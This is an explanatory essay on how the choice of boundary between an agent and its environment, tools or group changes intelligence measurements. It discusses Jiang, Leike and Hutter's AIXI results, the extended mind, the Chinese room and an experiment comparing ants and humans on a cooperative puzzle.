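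A program that always estimates 0.5 is exactly right with one situation, but with two it is wrong by 0.5 every time. A standard kind of theorem guarantees that a program will earn at least the best possible reward minus a penalty for its errors. Here the penalty is twice the square root of the average squared error. With one situation the error is 0, so the program is guaranteed 0.5. With two, the average squared error is 0.25, so the penalty is 1 and the guarantee is −0.5, which is useless because no reward is below 0. The program earns an average of 0.5 in both cases, since there is nothing else it could press.

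Jiang lists the quantities that depend on the boundary:

- the value of each situation, and of each action in it, under a given policy or under the best one;
- the best policy itself, and the total reward it can expect;
- the Bellman operators, which are rules for calculating the value of a situation from the values of the situations that follow it;
- the Bellman errors, which measure how far a set of estimates is from satisfying those rules.

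A fixed policy's expected total reward from the game's usual starting positions does not depend on where one draws the agent's boundary. An examiner can estimate it by averaging the program's total reward over many games.

Proposition 10 of Jiang's paper does not show that the best policy or the Bellman error depends on the boundary, although Abel and colleagues cite it as illustrating this. The list of these quantities comes from the paper's discussion. Proposition 10 concerns realizability, the common assumption that the correct values are among those the program can represent. It shows that in general no method can check this assumption from a limited record of play.

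The proof uses a program that can only predict one half. In one world every outcome is a fair coin toss, so the prediction is correct. In another world each situation has a fixed outcome of 0 or 1, chosen at random beforehand, so the prediction is always wrong by a half. If there are so many situations that the program almost never meets the same one twice, its records from the two worlds look alike. The worlds differ in whether the random draw is part of the situation, and boundary 0 differs from the later boundaries in the same way. An examiner therefore can't rely on a record of play to determine which description is right.

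Someone who could return to the same situation several times could tell the two worlds apart. But as Jiang points out, what counts as the same situation also depends on the boundary. If an engineer restores the game's whole memory, including the random number generator, the same chance events follow every time, but different events may follow if she only repeats the same button presses until the same screens appear.

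### A reversal without a single different move

The expected reward of a fixed policy doesn't depend on the boundary, so two programs that play the same game will always rank in the same order by reward. Problems can arise when an examiner combines results from several games. The games may award points very differently, so the examiner needs a common scale. A natural choice is to express each result as a share of the best attainable result, which is one of the quantities on Jiang's list.

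In this invented example, programs A and B play a coin game and a maze. In the coin game, the computer tosses a virtual coin, and the player earns 1 for guessing correctly. A always guesses and averages 0.5. B lets the clock run out in 40% of rounds and averages 0.3. The maze involves no chance, and a perfect player earns 1. A averages 0.6 in the maze, and B averages 0.9.

| | Coin game | Maze | Average share of the best, generator hidden | Average share of the best, generator visible |
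|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 80% | 55% |
| B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 75% | 60% |

If the agent's observations start at the screen, no program can average more than 0.5 in the coin game, so A's average of 0.5 is the best possible. At boundary 0, the outcome of the toss is already part of the situation, so the best possible average is 1 and A gets only half of that. This difference is enough to put B ahead overall, although neither program's button presses have changed.

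One objection to the last column is that no program could see the generator. Jiang makes a similar point about learning algorithms, which at boundary 0 are compared with an agent that knows the outcome of every random event in advance. For most purposes this is a good reason to prefer the later boundary. But generators in computer games are not truly random, and a player who worked out the pattern from earlier tosses would do better than 0.5. So the best attainable score for a player who sees only the screen also depends on what we assume that player can work out.

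The best policy can change as well as the best score. Jiang describes a game in which the player's moves affect the probability of winning a prize at the end. He then redescribes the final lottery as a choice between two buttons, where a hidden fact determines which one wins. An expert who can see this fact always presses the winning button, so it has no reason to play the earlier moves well. A learner who can't see it needs to play those moves well, and would learn nothing useful by imitating the expert. Something like this could happen in practice, because researchers have trained networks to imitate search programs that save and restore a game's entire memory, and such programs may use information that the network never gets.

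Jiang proposes proving guarantees that don't depend on the boundary. He replaces requirements about each situation with requirements about averages over data that the program could actually collect. In the one-button example, the estimate of 0.5 then counts as valid and the guarantee is 0.5 at either boundary. He does not want theorists to abandon the older analyses, which are mathematically easier. For an examiner, the closest equivalent is to publish the raw reward for each game next to any score given as a percentage of the best.

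### Learned layers and Bohr's stick

Moving the network's early layers outside the agent is stranger than moving the random number generator, because the layers learn. At first they may respond to nothing in particular, and after training they may distinguish the ball from the bat. If we count them as part of the environment, the environment changes during training, and we attribute the visual learning to it.

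Whether this is a mistake depends on what intelligence includes. In *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*, Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup ask how the field would change if it treated "state construction", or working out one's situation from raw observations, as a non-trivial part of intelligent behaviour. If they are right to include it, a boundary behind the early layers leaves out part of what the examiner wants to measure. A fixed boundary also may not suit a learner. In *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, Gupta (2024) suggests that the distinction between actions and observations can shift as an agent's control and understanding grow. For example, someone learning to type chooses individual keys at first, but with experience comes to choose words and hardly notices the keys.

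The same problem arises when people use tools. Abel and colleagues retell an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a person holds a stick. The stick may count as part of how the person acts and observes when they use it to feel the floor in a dark room, but not when they are checking it for cracks. Abel and colleagues also cite Anna Harutyunyan's 2020 essay "What is an agent?" for the point that we could plausibly draw the boundary around the person with or without the stick.

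In Bohr's example, the activity gives us a reason to prefer one boundary, and the same is often true of programs. An engineer who wants to know whether a network has learned to see should count its early layers as part of the agent. An engineer comparing two methods of choosing moves can leave the vision system out if both methods use the same finished one.

### A thermostat and four conditions

Abel and colleagues go further, because the boundary is only one of the four parts of their frame. Each part settles one condition of agency (boundary, source of action, goal and adaptation). They take this account largely from Barandiaran and colleagues (2009), and under it a system that fails any condition is not an agent. A household thermostat shows why each condition depends on a prior choice.

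The boundary might enclose only the temperature sensor and the switch, in which case the system's action is to close the switch. If the boundary also includes the boiler, the action is to produce heat. If it includes the person who sets the dial, the system chooses its own target temperature.

The thermostat turns on the heating, but one could also say that the source of the action is the cold air, or the person who set the dial. Abel and colleagues contrast a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over with a bird that flaps its wings. The energy for the wall's fall comes from the ball and its operator, so the wall doesn't seem to be acting. They argue that whether something counts as the source of an action depends on which variables we include in our causal description. Kenton and colleagues (2023) concede this about their own causal test for agents in *Discovering Agents*.

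The goal is even harder to identify, because every system that produces outputs behaves as if it had one. The broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees fits a goal, and so does a rock rolling downhill, whose goal would be to reach the bottom. Researchers who try to infer a system's rewards from its behaviour have long known a mathematical version of this problem. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because no choice is then worse than any other. They therefore add a principle, such as preferring simple explanations, to rule out goals they consider meaningless. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's principle is to ask how useful it is to explain the system in terms of goals.

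A working thermostat adapts in the sense that it turns on the heating when the house gets cold. But it follows the same rule every day, and on a stricter standard only a change in the rule would count as adapting. A "smart" thermostat that learns when the house is empty meets the stricter standard, unless we describe it as following one fixed rule for how to learn. Abel and colleagues cite earlier work by Abel and others which showed that whether a policy counts as adaptive always depends on which changes of behaviour we decide to include.

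Abel and colleagues argue philosophically, without a formal proof, and their supporting claims are more cautious than their conclusion. They write that "nearly all" agents have many plausible boundaries, that "there exist cases" in which the choice of variables changes the source of action, and that "many" systems are adaptive in one frame but not another. Their conclusion, however, covers every measurement of agency. It follows if it means only that someone has to choose a frame before measuring, but not if it means that a different reasonable frame would always give a different answer. A different reasonable frame probably wouldn't change the answer for the wall or the bird.

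The term "reference frame" comes from physics, where passengers on two different trains can measure different speeds for the same car and convert one measurement into the other. No such conversion exists yet for agency, and Abel and colleagues leave a precise definition of frames to later work. They also leave open how agency relates to intelligence, so their argument does not by itself show that intelligence scores depend on the frame. Jiang's list supports that conclusion more directly, because it concerns the best attainable reward and doesn't require us to decide whether a game-playing program is an agent.

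### Is it just a different agent?

An obvious objection is that redrawing the boundary picks out a different agent, so a different score is no surprise. A bicycle weighs less than a bicycle with its rider, but that doesn't make weight relative.

Abel and colleagues anticipate the objection and grant that it is natural to say we get a different agent. They reply that their argument does not depend on the boundary alone, because the other three conditions also need prior choices. This reply helps with the thermostat's goal, which we can change without moving the boundary, but it doesn't answer the objection when only the boundary changes.

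In those cases, the objection succeeds as long as people carefully label which agent they mean. To use invented figures, an engineer might report that the network with its early layers learned the game from nothing in ten million frames, and that the decision-making part alone learned it in one million when given the finished early layers. These statements describe different systems, so both can be true, and neither is relative to an observer.

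The objection fails when a single name and a single conclusion cover both boundaries. "Program A plays better than program B" is true in the fourth column of the earlier table and false in the fifth. Both columns describe the same file, so a reader who sees that sentence in an advertisement will apply it to the program she can buy. To defend the sentence, the objector would have to say that the file contains two agents, one that plays the coin game perfectly and one that gets only half of what it could, and that both press the same buttons at the same moments. This is consistent, but the reader can then no longer tell from the name "program A" which agent the advertisement is about.

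The objection therefore shows that the apparent disagreement comes from an incomplete claim. Someone who says that A is better also has to say where A's observations begin. Whether A is better is then not a matter of opinion, although people may still disagree about which version of the claim is worth knowing.

### The reference machine

The last part to move across the agent's boundary is the machine that runs the program. The Legg-Hutter formula for intelligence uses such a machine as a reference and gives more weight to environments that a shorter program can describe on it, so an agent's score can depend on which machine is chosen.

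The choice of reference machine matters little for pure prediction, because a predictor that prefers simple explanations makes only a limited number of extra mistakes if it measures simplicity on a different machine. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that agents that act have no such guarantee. The paper studies AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every environment a computer could simulate, gives the simple ones more weight, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. No real computer can run AIXI exactly. By construction, AIXI gets the highest possible Legg-Hutter score if the agent and the test use the same reference machine.

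Leike and Hutter first change the machine that AIXI uses to one that makes a certain environment very simple to describe. This environment behaves normally while the agent follows some fixed policy, but gives no reward ever again once the agent deviates. AIXI now gives this environment so much weight that it follows the policy unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. Because it never deviates, it never finds out that the rewards would continue if it did. For instance, if the policy got only every third digit right in a game of predicting ones and zeros, AIXI would also get a third right, while random guessing would get half. With a bad enough policy, AIXI's score can come as close as we like to the lowest possible.

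A predictor avoids this problem because it receives the right answer whatever it guessed. An agent observes only the results of the actions it takes, so if its initial assumptions lead it to explore too little, it may never correct them.

Leike and Hutter then keep AIXI the same and change the examiner's machine. Suppose AIXI's usual first move in some environment leads to zero reward forever, and any other first move leads to full reward forever. If the examiner gives this environment 99% of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while an agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99. An examiner can similarly give any policy that a computer could carry out, even doing nothing, a score very close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

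A ranking can also reverse without such extreme environments. With only two environments, for example, agent A might earn 1.0 in the first and 0.2 in the second, while agent B earns 0.4 and 0.9.

| Weight of first / second environment | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.80 |

The order changes when the first environment's weight falls below about 0.54. Each extra bit of program length halves an environment's weight, so the first environment gets four times the weight of the second if its shortest program is two bits shorter. On a machine where it is two bits longer, the second environment gets four times the weight of the first.

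This reversal comes from a choice of weights. The agents, their moves and their boundaries stay the same, and the examiner changes only how much each environment counts.

### Bennett's argument about software

In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, Michael Timothy Bennett (2023) turns Leike and Hutter's result into a question about the boundary. He calls the software f₁, the interpreter that runs it f₂, and the world in which it pursues its goals f₃. The outcome is f₃(f₂(f₁)), meaning that the interpreter acts on the software and the world responds to what the interpreter does. Success depends on f₂(f₁), so a claim about the intelligence of f₁ alone leaves out the interpreter's effect.

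Bennett thinks that AI researchers treat software as a mind and hardware as the body it controls, although software is only a configuration of hardware. He calls this mistake "computational dualism", after Descartes' view that an immaterial mind controls the body. A program that plays a fast video game may win on a computer where it chooses each move in a hundredth of a second, and lose on one where it needs a whole second. The code alone doesn't determine the score, so we need to decide whether the computer is part of the agent.

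Bennett's argument fits one half of Leike and Hutter's result better than the other. When they change AIXI's own machine, the agent behaves differently, so the name "AIXI" doesn't fully specify an agent, and the question is what belongs to it. When they change the examiner's machine, AIXI behaves exactly as before and only the weights differ. In both cases, the reference machine is used to measure simplicity, not to run AIXI. Bennett admits that his three-part notation is informal and involves "significant abuse of notation", and it fits poorly here because it treats the measure of simplicity as the interpreter.

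Bennett also proposes an alternative, which drops the division between agent and environment and treats thinking as something that happens in the world. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) make a similar complaint in *Embedded Agency*, that traditional models treat an agent as cleanly separated from its environment. Bennett describes a part of the world, such as one particular computer, by a finite vocabulary of facts about it, which he calls an abstraction layer. A task consists of inputs and the outputs that count as correct. An intelligent system learns from few examples, and he argues that it does so best by choosing the policy that rules out the fewest possibilities while still fitting the examples. He claims that this gives an objective upper limit on intelligence.

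The claim is hard to accept in full, because several of the old choices still have to be made under new names. Someone has to pick the vocabulary, which amounts to picking both a boundary and a level of description. Bennett says the ideal vocabulary would contain every possible fact, but he concedes that no system we can build could use it. He also calls the division of outputs into correct and incorrect arbitrary, and he gives every task equal weight on the grounds that the world has no preferences among goals.

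Weighting environments equally is still a choice of weights. In the example with two environments, equal weights put B ahead by 0.65 to 0.60. If we split the first environment into two versions that differ only in colour and weight all three equally, A leads by 0.73 to 0.57. Bennett's tasks have the same problem if a richer vocabulary adds more tasks of one kind than of another.

### Do natural machines solve the problem?

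The most common reply to Leike and Hutter is that nobody would use such peculiar reference machines, and they agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural. One of them makes every agent equally intelligent for the first m steps. It treats the first m bits of every program as a key that scrambles the agent's actions, so the actions make no difference on average over all the keys. But on this machine every program must be longer than m bits, and no ordinary programming language would have this requirement if m were a million.

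One could exclude such machines by requiring that programs for an ordinary machine also run on the new one with only a short translator, and vice versa. This works well against the scrambling machine, whose translator takes m bits, but much less well against the machine that makes AIXI obey a fixed policy. By Leike and Hutter's figures, ten bits are enough to translate ordinary programs to run on that machine, even if AIXI must obey whenever it expects more than a thousandth of the maximum reward. Translating in the other direction requires a description of the policy, which is very short for a policy such as doing nothing.

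The requirement also assumes an ordinary machine to compare the others with, so, as Leike and Hutter note, we still have to choose that machine. They describe Müller's (2010) attempt to avoid this choice by finding a natural weighting of machines based on how easily each can simulate the others. He found that no stable weighting of this kind exists.

The reply is still useful in practice. A typical description will probably differ modestly in length between two ordinary programming languages, and a modest change in the weights reverses only close rankings. If one agent does better than another in every environment on the test, no choice of weights can reverse their order. But this guarantee is possible only because the test covers a limited set of environments. Leike and Hutter also prove that no agent is better than another across all the environments a computer could simulate, because for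 any policy there is an environment that rewards it and punishes its rival. An examiner who wants a ranking that holds for every choice of reference machine therefore has to leave out some environments and say which ones.

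## A man with a notebook and a man with a rulebook: whether tools count

An engineer can move the boundary inside a game-playing program without changing which buttons it presses. Where to draw the boundary between people and their tools has more practical consequences, because a person can lose a tool or put it down. Philosophers have argued about this boundary largely through two thought experiments. In one, a man keeps his memories in a notebook. In the other, a man follows a rulebook to answer questions in Chinese, which he can't read.

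### Otto and his notebook

*The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) describes a woman, Inga, who hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook, and walks to 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she thought about it. In their view, information counts as a belief because of the role it plays in guiding action, and the notebook plays the same role for Otto as memory does for Inga.

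Clark and Chalmers reach this view by imagining an outside process happening inside the head. If we would then call it part of someone's thinking without hesitation, they argue, we should also do so when it happens outside the head. Their example is the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio calculated that turning a shape by 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the mind, but only about 300 with a button, including the time to select the button. Players often press it to find out whether a shape fits. Clark and Chalmers imagine a brain implant that turns shapes as fast as the button does, and ask why we should count the implant as part of the player's thinking but not the button.

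They don't think that every useful object counts. Four features make Otto's case a clear one:

- He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant.
- He can get at the information easily.
- He trusts it automatically.
- He consciously accepted it in the past, which is why it is there.

Clark and Chalmers have doubts about the fourth criterion, since people may acquire some beliefs without noticing. A guidebook that Otto consulted once would not count, and in 1998 they thought the Internet would not meet the criteria for most people. They accept that some intermediate cases may have no definite answer.

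One objection is that Otto can lose his notebook, or can't read it in the dark. Clark and Chalmers reply that Inga also loses access to her memory when asleep or drunk, and that what matters is whether the information is usually there when needed. They conclude that Otto himself is best regarded as a man plus a notebook. This moves the boundary of the whole agent, so a test of how well Otto finds his way should include the notebook.

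### Coupled to the mind or part of it

The philosopher Fred Adams, who also denies that single cells have cognition, rejects this conclusion. In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, he and Aizawa accuse Clark of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", which is to infer that an object is part of someone's thinking because the two are closely connected. A cyclist's speed depends on the road, for example, but the road isn't part of the cyclist. Clark's reply, *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, quotes their joke that he would say a pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4 because it was coupled to the mathematician.

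In *Cognitive Spread*, Zed Adams and Chauncey Maher deny that the main argument for the extended mind commits this fallacy. That seems right about Otto, because Clark and Chalmers appeal to the work the notebook does, and its close connection to Otto matters only because the notebook couldn't do that work without it. Clark and Chalmers come closer to the fallacy when they suggest that a person and a tool form a cognitive system partly because the person does worse without the tool, which is equally true of the cyclist and the road. In *The coupling-constitution fallacy revisited* (2012), an abstract on the blog Man Without Qualities, Aizawa maintains that even the simplest form of the mistake remains common, although most people recognise it as a mistake.

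Adams and Maher add the condition that the system as a whole must take responsibility for the meaning of what it does. Otto and his notebook might satisfy it, since Otto would cross out a wrong address. But one could also say that Otto alone takes responsibility and that the notebook is just what he corrects.

Robert Rupert, another critic, objects in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (2004) to the claim that parts of the environment are literally parts of our cognitive states. On his alternative, the "embedded" view, cognition can depend heavily on the environment but, as Wilson (2013) explains, takes place solely within the head. Rupert also presents a dilemma about the fourth feature of Otto's case. If information counts only when the person has consciously accepted it, then a process inside the head determines what belongs to the mind, which favours the embedded view.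 If conscious acceptance isn't necessary, the mind may include telephone directories and much of the Internet.

Clark and Chalmers can exclude most directories because people seldom consult them. They can't so easily exclude a phone that its owner checks before every journey and trusts without question, so the dilemma is probably harder to escape now than it was in 2004. The behaviour of Otto and the Tetris players doesn't settle which view is right, because on both views Otto will reach 53rd Street and the players will press the button. According to Metapsychology's review, Rupert argues in his later book, *Cognitive Systems and the Extended Mind*, that the traditional view can accommodate whatever is attractive in the newer ones.

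### The battery, the wire and the socket

Clark and Chalmers write about beliefs and thinking. In *Extended Intelligence*, Barack and Jaegle (2022) make a similar claim about intelligence, which they define as the disposition to perform tasks successfully. A disposition is a property that shows only in certain circumstances. A glass is fragile even before anyone drops it, and a student who is good at mathematics could solve problems she has never seen. The definition doesn't specify a mechanism, so two people with different brains can be equally intelligent. It also allows for degrees above some minimum, just as a beginner can play tennis badly while a rock can't play at all.

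Barack and Jaegle consider a battery, a copper wire and a bulb socket to work out which system has a disposition. Connected in a circuit, the three will light any working bulb that someone screws in. The battery can produce a current, the wire can carry one and the socket can pass one on, but no single part or pair of parts can light a bulb, so only all three together have the disposition to do so.

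On this account, a system has a disposition if the whole has it and no smaller subsystem does. Barack and Jaegle add that some change, such as a short circuit, must be able to stop the disposition from showing. Philosophers call such a change a "fink" if it takes effect just when something triggers the disposition. Barack and Jaegle argue that nothing can be its own fink, because a thing that always fails by its own nature never had the disposition. If a supposed system fails without interference, either it lacks the disposition or its boundary is in the wrong place.

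Barack and Jaegle apply this test to three men with Alzheimer's disease. In their version, Otto has no notebook, but he eventually reaches the Metropolitan Museum by turning at random, because Manhattan's street grid limits where he can go. Notto has a notebook and gets there more reliably. Wotto has lost his phone in the woods and can't find his way back to his car. Otto and Wotto have the same impairment and no aids, so the street grid must make the difference. They conclude that an agent alone always fails the test, and that intelligence belongs to an "agent-in-context", which may include tools, streets, language and other people.

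This conclusion depends on what the examiner counts as the trigger. The circuit can't produce light without a bulb, yet Barack and Jaegle leave the bulb out of the system because screwing it in is the trigger. They treat Manhattan as part of the trigger in one case but not in another. Otto passes when they ask whether he would navigate if someone placed him in Manhattan, and fails when they consider him without Manhattan. If being in Manhattan is part of the trigger, the man alone can have the disposition. But by the same reasoning, the battery alone could have the disposition to light bulbs if the trigger included attaching a wire and a socket. The test therefore gives an answer only after someone has decided what belongs to the trigger, and that decision largely settles where the boundary lies.

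Barack and Jaegle recognise a related problem, which they call profound. A plant needs carbon dioxide to produce oxygen, but the carbon dioxide in the air is not part of the plant, so it is unclear why the streets should be part of what is intelligent. They propose that something in the context counts only if it is specific to a type of task. Otto needs oxygen to navigate, but he also needs it to play tennis and do mathematics, so oxygen does not count. They exempt the agent itself, which they presuppose, from this condition, and they admit that their conditions won't settle every case.

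Oddly, the proposal excludes the notebook of Clark and Chalmers's Otto from the system, as it does oxygen, because he uses it for all sorts of tasks, but includes a street map that he uses only in Manhattan. Clark and Chalmers, by contrast, favour including the notebook because it is a constant in his life. One could answer that the page with the museum's address counts even if the rest of the notebook doesn't, but then Otto's boundary would change whenever he changed tasks.

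### The axe maker and the button pusher

Barack and Jaegle first conclude that intelligence is bound to its context. They imagine Fred, who makes the finest stone axes of the Mousterian period after years of apprenticeship, and George, who pushes buttons in an automated factory in the year 3000. Fred seems more skilled, but George produces far better tools, and each would do badly on a test designed for the other's world. We also can't assume that Fred would have surpassed George if he had grown up in George's world, because his success depended partly on his family's status and his willingness to submit to a master.

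George is an awkward example for their own test, however. The factory still makes tools when he isn't paying attention, only less efficiently. So a smaller subsystem, the factory without George, already has the disposition to make tools, and George only adds efficiency.

The second consequence they draw is that intelligence is specific to a task. They treat a mathematics exam with a calculator and the same exam without one as different tasks, so on their view Ben overtakes Ann only by taking a different test.

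The third is that intelligence is "incommensurable", meaning that no single scale applies to all agents and contexts. Someone has to decide how much each test counts before ranking two agents with different strengths, as with the weights in the Legg-Hutter formula. Barack and Jaegle make the same point about the general factor that psychologists calculate from IQ tests, saying that it measures performance on tests in classroom-like settings.

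The word "incommensurable" is stronger than their claim, because they allow us to compare agents on a stated task, or across many tasks once someone has chosen the weights. They also say that artificial general intelligence in the strict sense is impossible. Their argument supports the view that nothing can be good at tasks in general, with no task or context specified, but it doesn't rule out a machine that outperforms every person at every task people now do. They reply that such a machine would change the context in which people live, but an examiner could still give the machine and the people the same tests under the same conditions.

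### Does Otto change between morning and evening?

If intelligence belongs to an agent together with its context, every small change in the context seems to create a new bearer of intelligence. Otto with his notebook in the morning would be a different system from Otto with his notebook in the evening, and nobody could compare them. Barack and Jaegle raise this problem themselves and answer it with an analogy. In the equation y = mx + b, the parameters m and b define a particular line, while the variables x and y change along it. Similarly, some features of a context define the agent-in-context, and others can change without creating a new one. The notebook might be a parameter, for instance, and the time of day a variable.

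However, Barack and Jaegle decline to say which features are which. They accept that their view is compatible with every feature being a parameter, which would bring back the original problem. They show that intelligence doesn't have to be so specific, but they don't show how specific it is.

Treating the notebook as a parameter or as a variable can change who ranks higher. Suppose, to use invented figures, that Otto reaches his destination on 90% of trips with the notebook and 20% without it, while Inga succeeds on 85%. If the notebook is a parameter, Otto with it and Otto without it are separate systems, one ahead of Inga and the other far behind. If its presence is a variable, Otto is a single system whose score depends on how often he has the notebook. He then beats Inga only if he has it on more than about 93% of trips; he averages 86.5% if he has it on 95% of trips and 83% if he has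 it on 90%.

Barack and Jaegle could have used statisticians' reason for holding some things fixed. A fitted line predicts new cases well only if whatever the statistician held fixed stays the same in those cases. Someone deciding whether Otto can live alone should therefore test him with the notebook available as often as it is in his daily life. Clark and Chalmers's emphasis on constant access is useful here, even to someone who thinks all of Otto's beliefs are in his head. A doctor tracking his disease would instead want his score without the notebook.

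### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagines a man who, unlike Otto with his notebook, doesn't understand the symbols he uses. Searle was responding to some researchers' claim that programs like those by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale literally understood the simple stories they answered questions about. Given a story in which a man stormed out of a restaurant without paying because his hamburger was burnt, such a program could answer that the man hadn't eaten the hamburger.

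Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He knows no Chinese, but he can use the rules to match symbols by shape and choose which ones to hand out in response to others. People outside pass in stories and questions, and the rules are so good that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, though he still doesn't understand a word. Since he does everything a computer running the same rules as a program would do, he concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

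The "systems reply" widens the boundary from the man to a system that also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stored symbols. On this view, the whole system understands Chinese. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, the objection is that Searle's example makes us focus on the wrong agent. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, even outdoors. He would then contain the whole system and still understand no Chinese.

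Memorising the rules changes who has the ability to answer. By Barack and Jaegle's subsystem test, the ability at first belongs to the man and the rulebook together, because neither can answer questions in Chinese alone. Once he has memorised the rules, it belongs to the man, who can answer anywhere. Searle and his critics agree about the answers but disagree about understanding. Searle, Clark and Chalmers all hold that moving symbols from paper into the head makes no difference in principle. Clark and Chalmers infer that paper can do as much as memory, whereas Searle infers that memorising the rules gives the man no more understanding than the paper did.

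Some defenders of the systems reply say that the man then contains two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle objects that the English subsystem knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. He also argues that if inputs, outputs and a program were enough for understanding, we would have to say the stomach understands things, since at some level of description it processes information.

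Searle's argument about memorising the rules has a weak step. He says that the system can't understand Chinese because it is just a part of the man, who doesn't understand it. But a part of a person can do things that the person can't, as when someone's immune system distinguishes two viruses that he couldn't tell apart. So the memorised system might or might not understand Chinese. Searle is right that correct answers alone don't settle the question, but asking the man doesn't settle it either.

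### Scoring the rulebook

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, complains that the systems reply can't say where in the room the understanding is or how to measure it. His own answer is that the rulebook contains the intelligence, and he offers a way to score it:

I(S) = log₂ N(S) / C(S)

Here N(S) is the number of independent outputs a system S can produce, meaning outputs that nobody could predict from one another. C(S) is the number of bits needed to describe S, and I(S) is its "intelligence density". For Choi, a system "knows" a subject if its description stays the same length while its number of outputs grows without limit.

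A rulebook could either list every answer or give procedures for working answers out. Choi argues that a finite book must use procedures, because someone could ask about infinitely many sums. Even if conversations were limited to 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000, a list with one reply for each would need 10⁴⁰⁰ entries, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Choi also claims that where we can specify which answers are correct, arranging symbols in the right way is enough for meaning. But Searle allowed from the start that the room's answers were as good as a native speaker's, so Choi is offering a different account of meaning and has not shown that the man or the room understands in Searle's sense.

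The rulebook's section on multiplication gives a small example. A list of the 100 products of one-digit numbers takes about 700 bits, at 7 bits each. Choi's procedure uses this list plus about 100 bits of rules for larger numbers, or about 800 bits in total. A list for two-digit numbers has 10,000 entries, which take 70,000 bits at the same rate.

| Numbers multiplied | Density of the list | Density of the procedure |
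|---|---|---|
| One digit | 6.64 / 700 = 0.0095 | 6.64 / 800 = 0.0083 |
| Two digits | 13.29 / 70,000 = 0.00019 | 13.29 / 800 = 0.0166 |

Choi's paper gives a density of 0.00005 for the two-digit list, but his own figures lead to 0.00019. The list scores higher for one-digit numbers and the procedure for two-digit numbers. Choi cares more about the trend, in which the procedure's density rises with every extra digit while the list's falls. He counts pairs of numbers as outputs, although 3 × 4 and 2 × 6 have the same product. This inflates N equally for both, so within each row the shorter description has the higher density.

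These scores leave out the man, without whom the book does nothing. Choi writes that the boundary should enclose everything that contributes to the output, which would seem to include him. Choi estimates that the brain's synapses hold about 10¹⁴ bits. Adding them lowers both two-digit scores to about 1.3 × 10⁻¹³ and shrinks the procedure's lead to less than one part in a billion. It also changes the trend. At 7 bits per entry, the list's density now rises up to six-digit numbers, because the list still holds few bits compared with the man's brain, and then falls at seven digits. An examiner who stopped at six digits would see a list of answers show the rising density that Choi associates with knowledge.

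Choi's treatment of scratch paper also conflicts with his rule. He describes a man who can add only single digits but multiplies large numbers by repeated addition on paper. The paper contributes to the answer, yet Choi leaves it outside the system, along with the loop of repeated steps. If the paper were inside, the system's description would grow with the length of the numbers. Two n-digit numbers and their product take up about 4n digits, or 13.3n bits. With the 800-bit procedure, the density would be 6.64n / (800 + 13.3n), which never rises above 0.5. By Choi's definition, the man and his paper would then not know multiplication, even though they compute products.

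There is a good case for leaving the paper out, since computer scientists normally separate a machine from the tape it writes on, and blank paper can be described very briefly. But Choi doesn't make the same allowance for an electronic adding circuit. He says the circuit doesn't know addition, because it needs more components to handle longer numbers, even though the extra components are copies of the ones it already has.

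## Ants and people moving the same load: individuals and groups

Unlike a notebook, a colleague can take a test alone. When people or animals work together, an examiner can score each of them alone, score them as a group, and compare the results. It is hard to find a test that both an individual and a group can take. A single neuron and a brain, for example, never face the same problem. *The 2025 motile active matter roadmap* argues that a quantitative study of group cognition has to start with puzzles that can be given to groups of every size.

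### One puzzle at several sizes

In *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans*, Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues (2025) used a puzzle based on moving a piano through a narrow house. Solvers had to get a T-shaped object through two narrow openings. This requires an indirect series of moves, and the obvious first move, pushing the long end into the first opening, is wrong. Because the difficulty lies in the shapes, the experimenters could build the puzzle at any size with the same proportions.

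The ants were longhorn crazy ants (*Paratrechina longicornis*), which are about 2.5 millimetres long and are one of the few species that, like people, carry large loads together. They worked alone or in groups of about seven or about 80, according to Giancotti's blog post *My Notes on*, which quotes the paper at length. People also worked alone or in groups, and the Weizmann Institute's *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans* describes a version of the puzzle large enough for 26 people. The ants pulled a food-scented, T-shaped load towards their nest, and the people moved one with wheels and handles.

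Some groups of people could talk freely. Others wore masks and glasses and could not speak or gesture, so they could influence one another only by pulling on the handles, which contained force sensors. This made them more like the ants, which communicate mainly through forces in this task because their scent signals are of little use in it.

Dreyer and colleagues measured success as the share of solvers that got the load through within a given path length or number of attempts, so time spent thinking did not count against a solver.

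### Which order changes

Very few single ants solved the puzzle. Groups of about seven eventually solved it around half the time, and groups of about 80 always did.

Unlike ants, people who couldn't talk did worse in groups than alone. Giancotti estimates from the paper's charts that about 60% of single people solved the puzzle in under 13 attempts, compared with only about 17% of silent groups and about 75% of groups that could talk. These are one reader's estimates, but they agree with the paper's written findings that silent groups did significantly worse than individuals and talking groups did marginally better.

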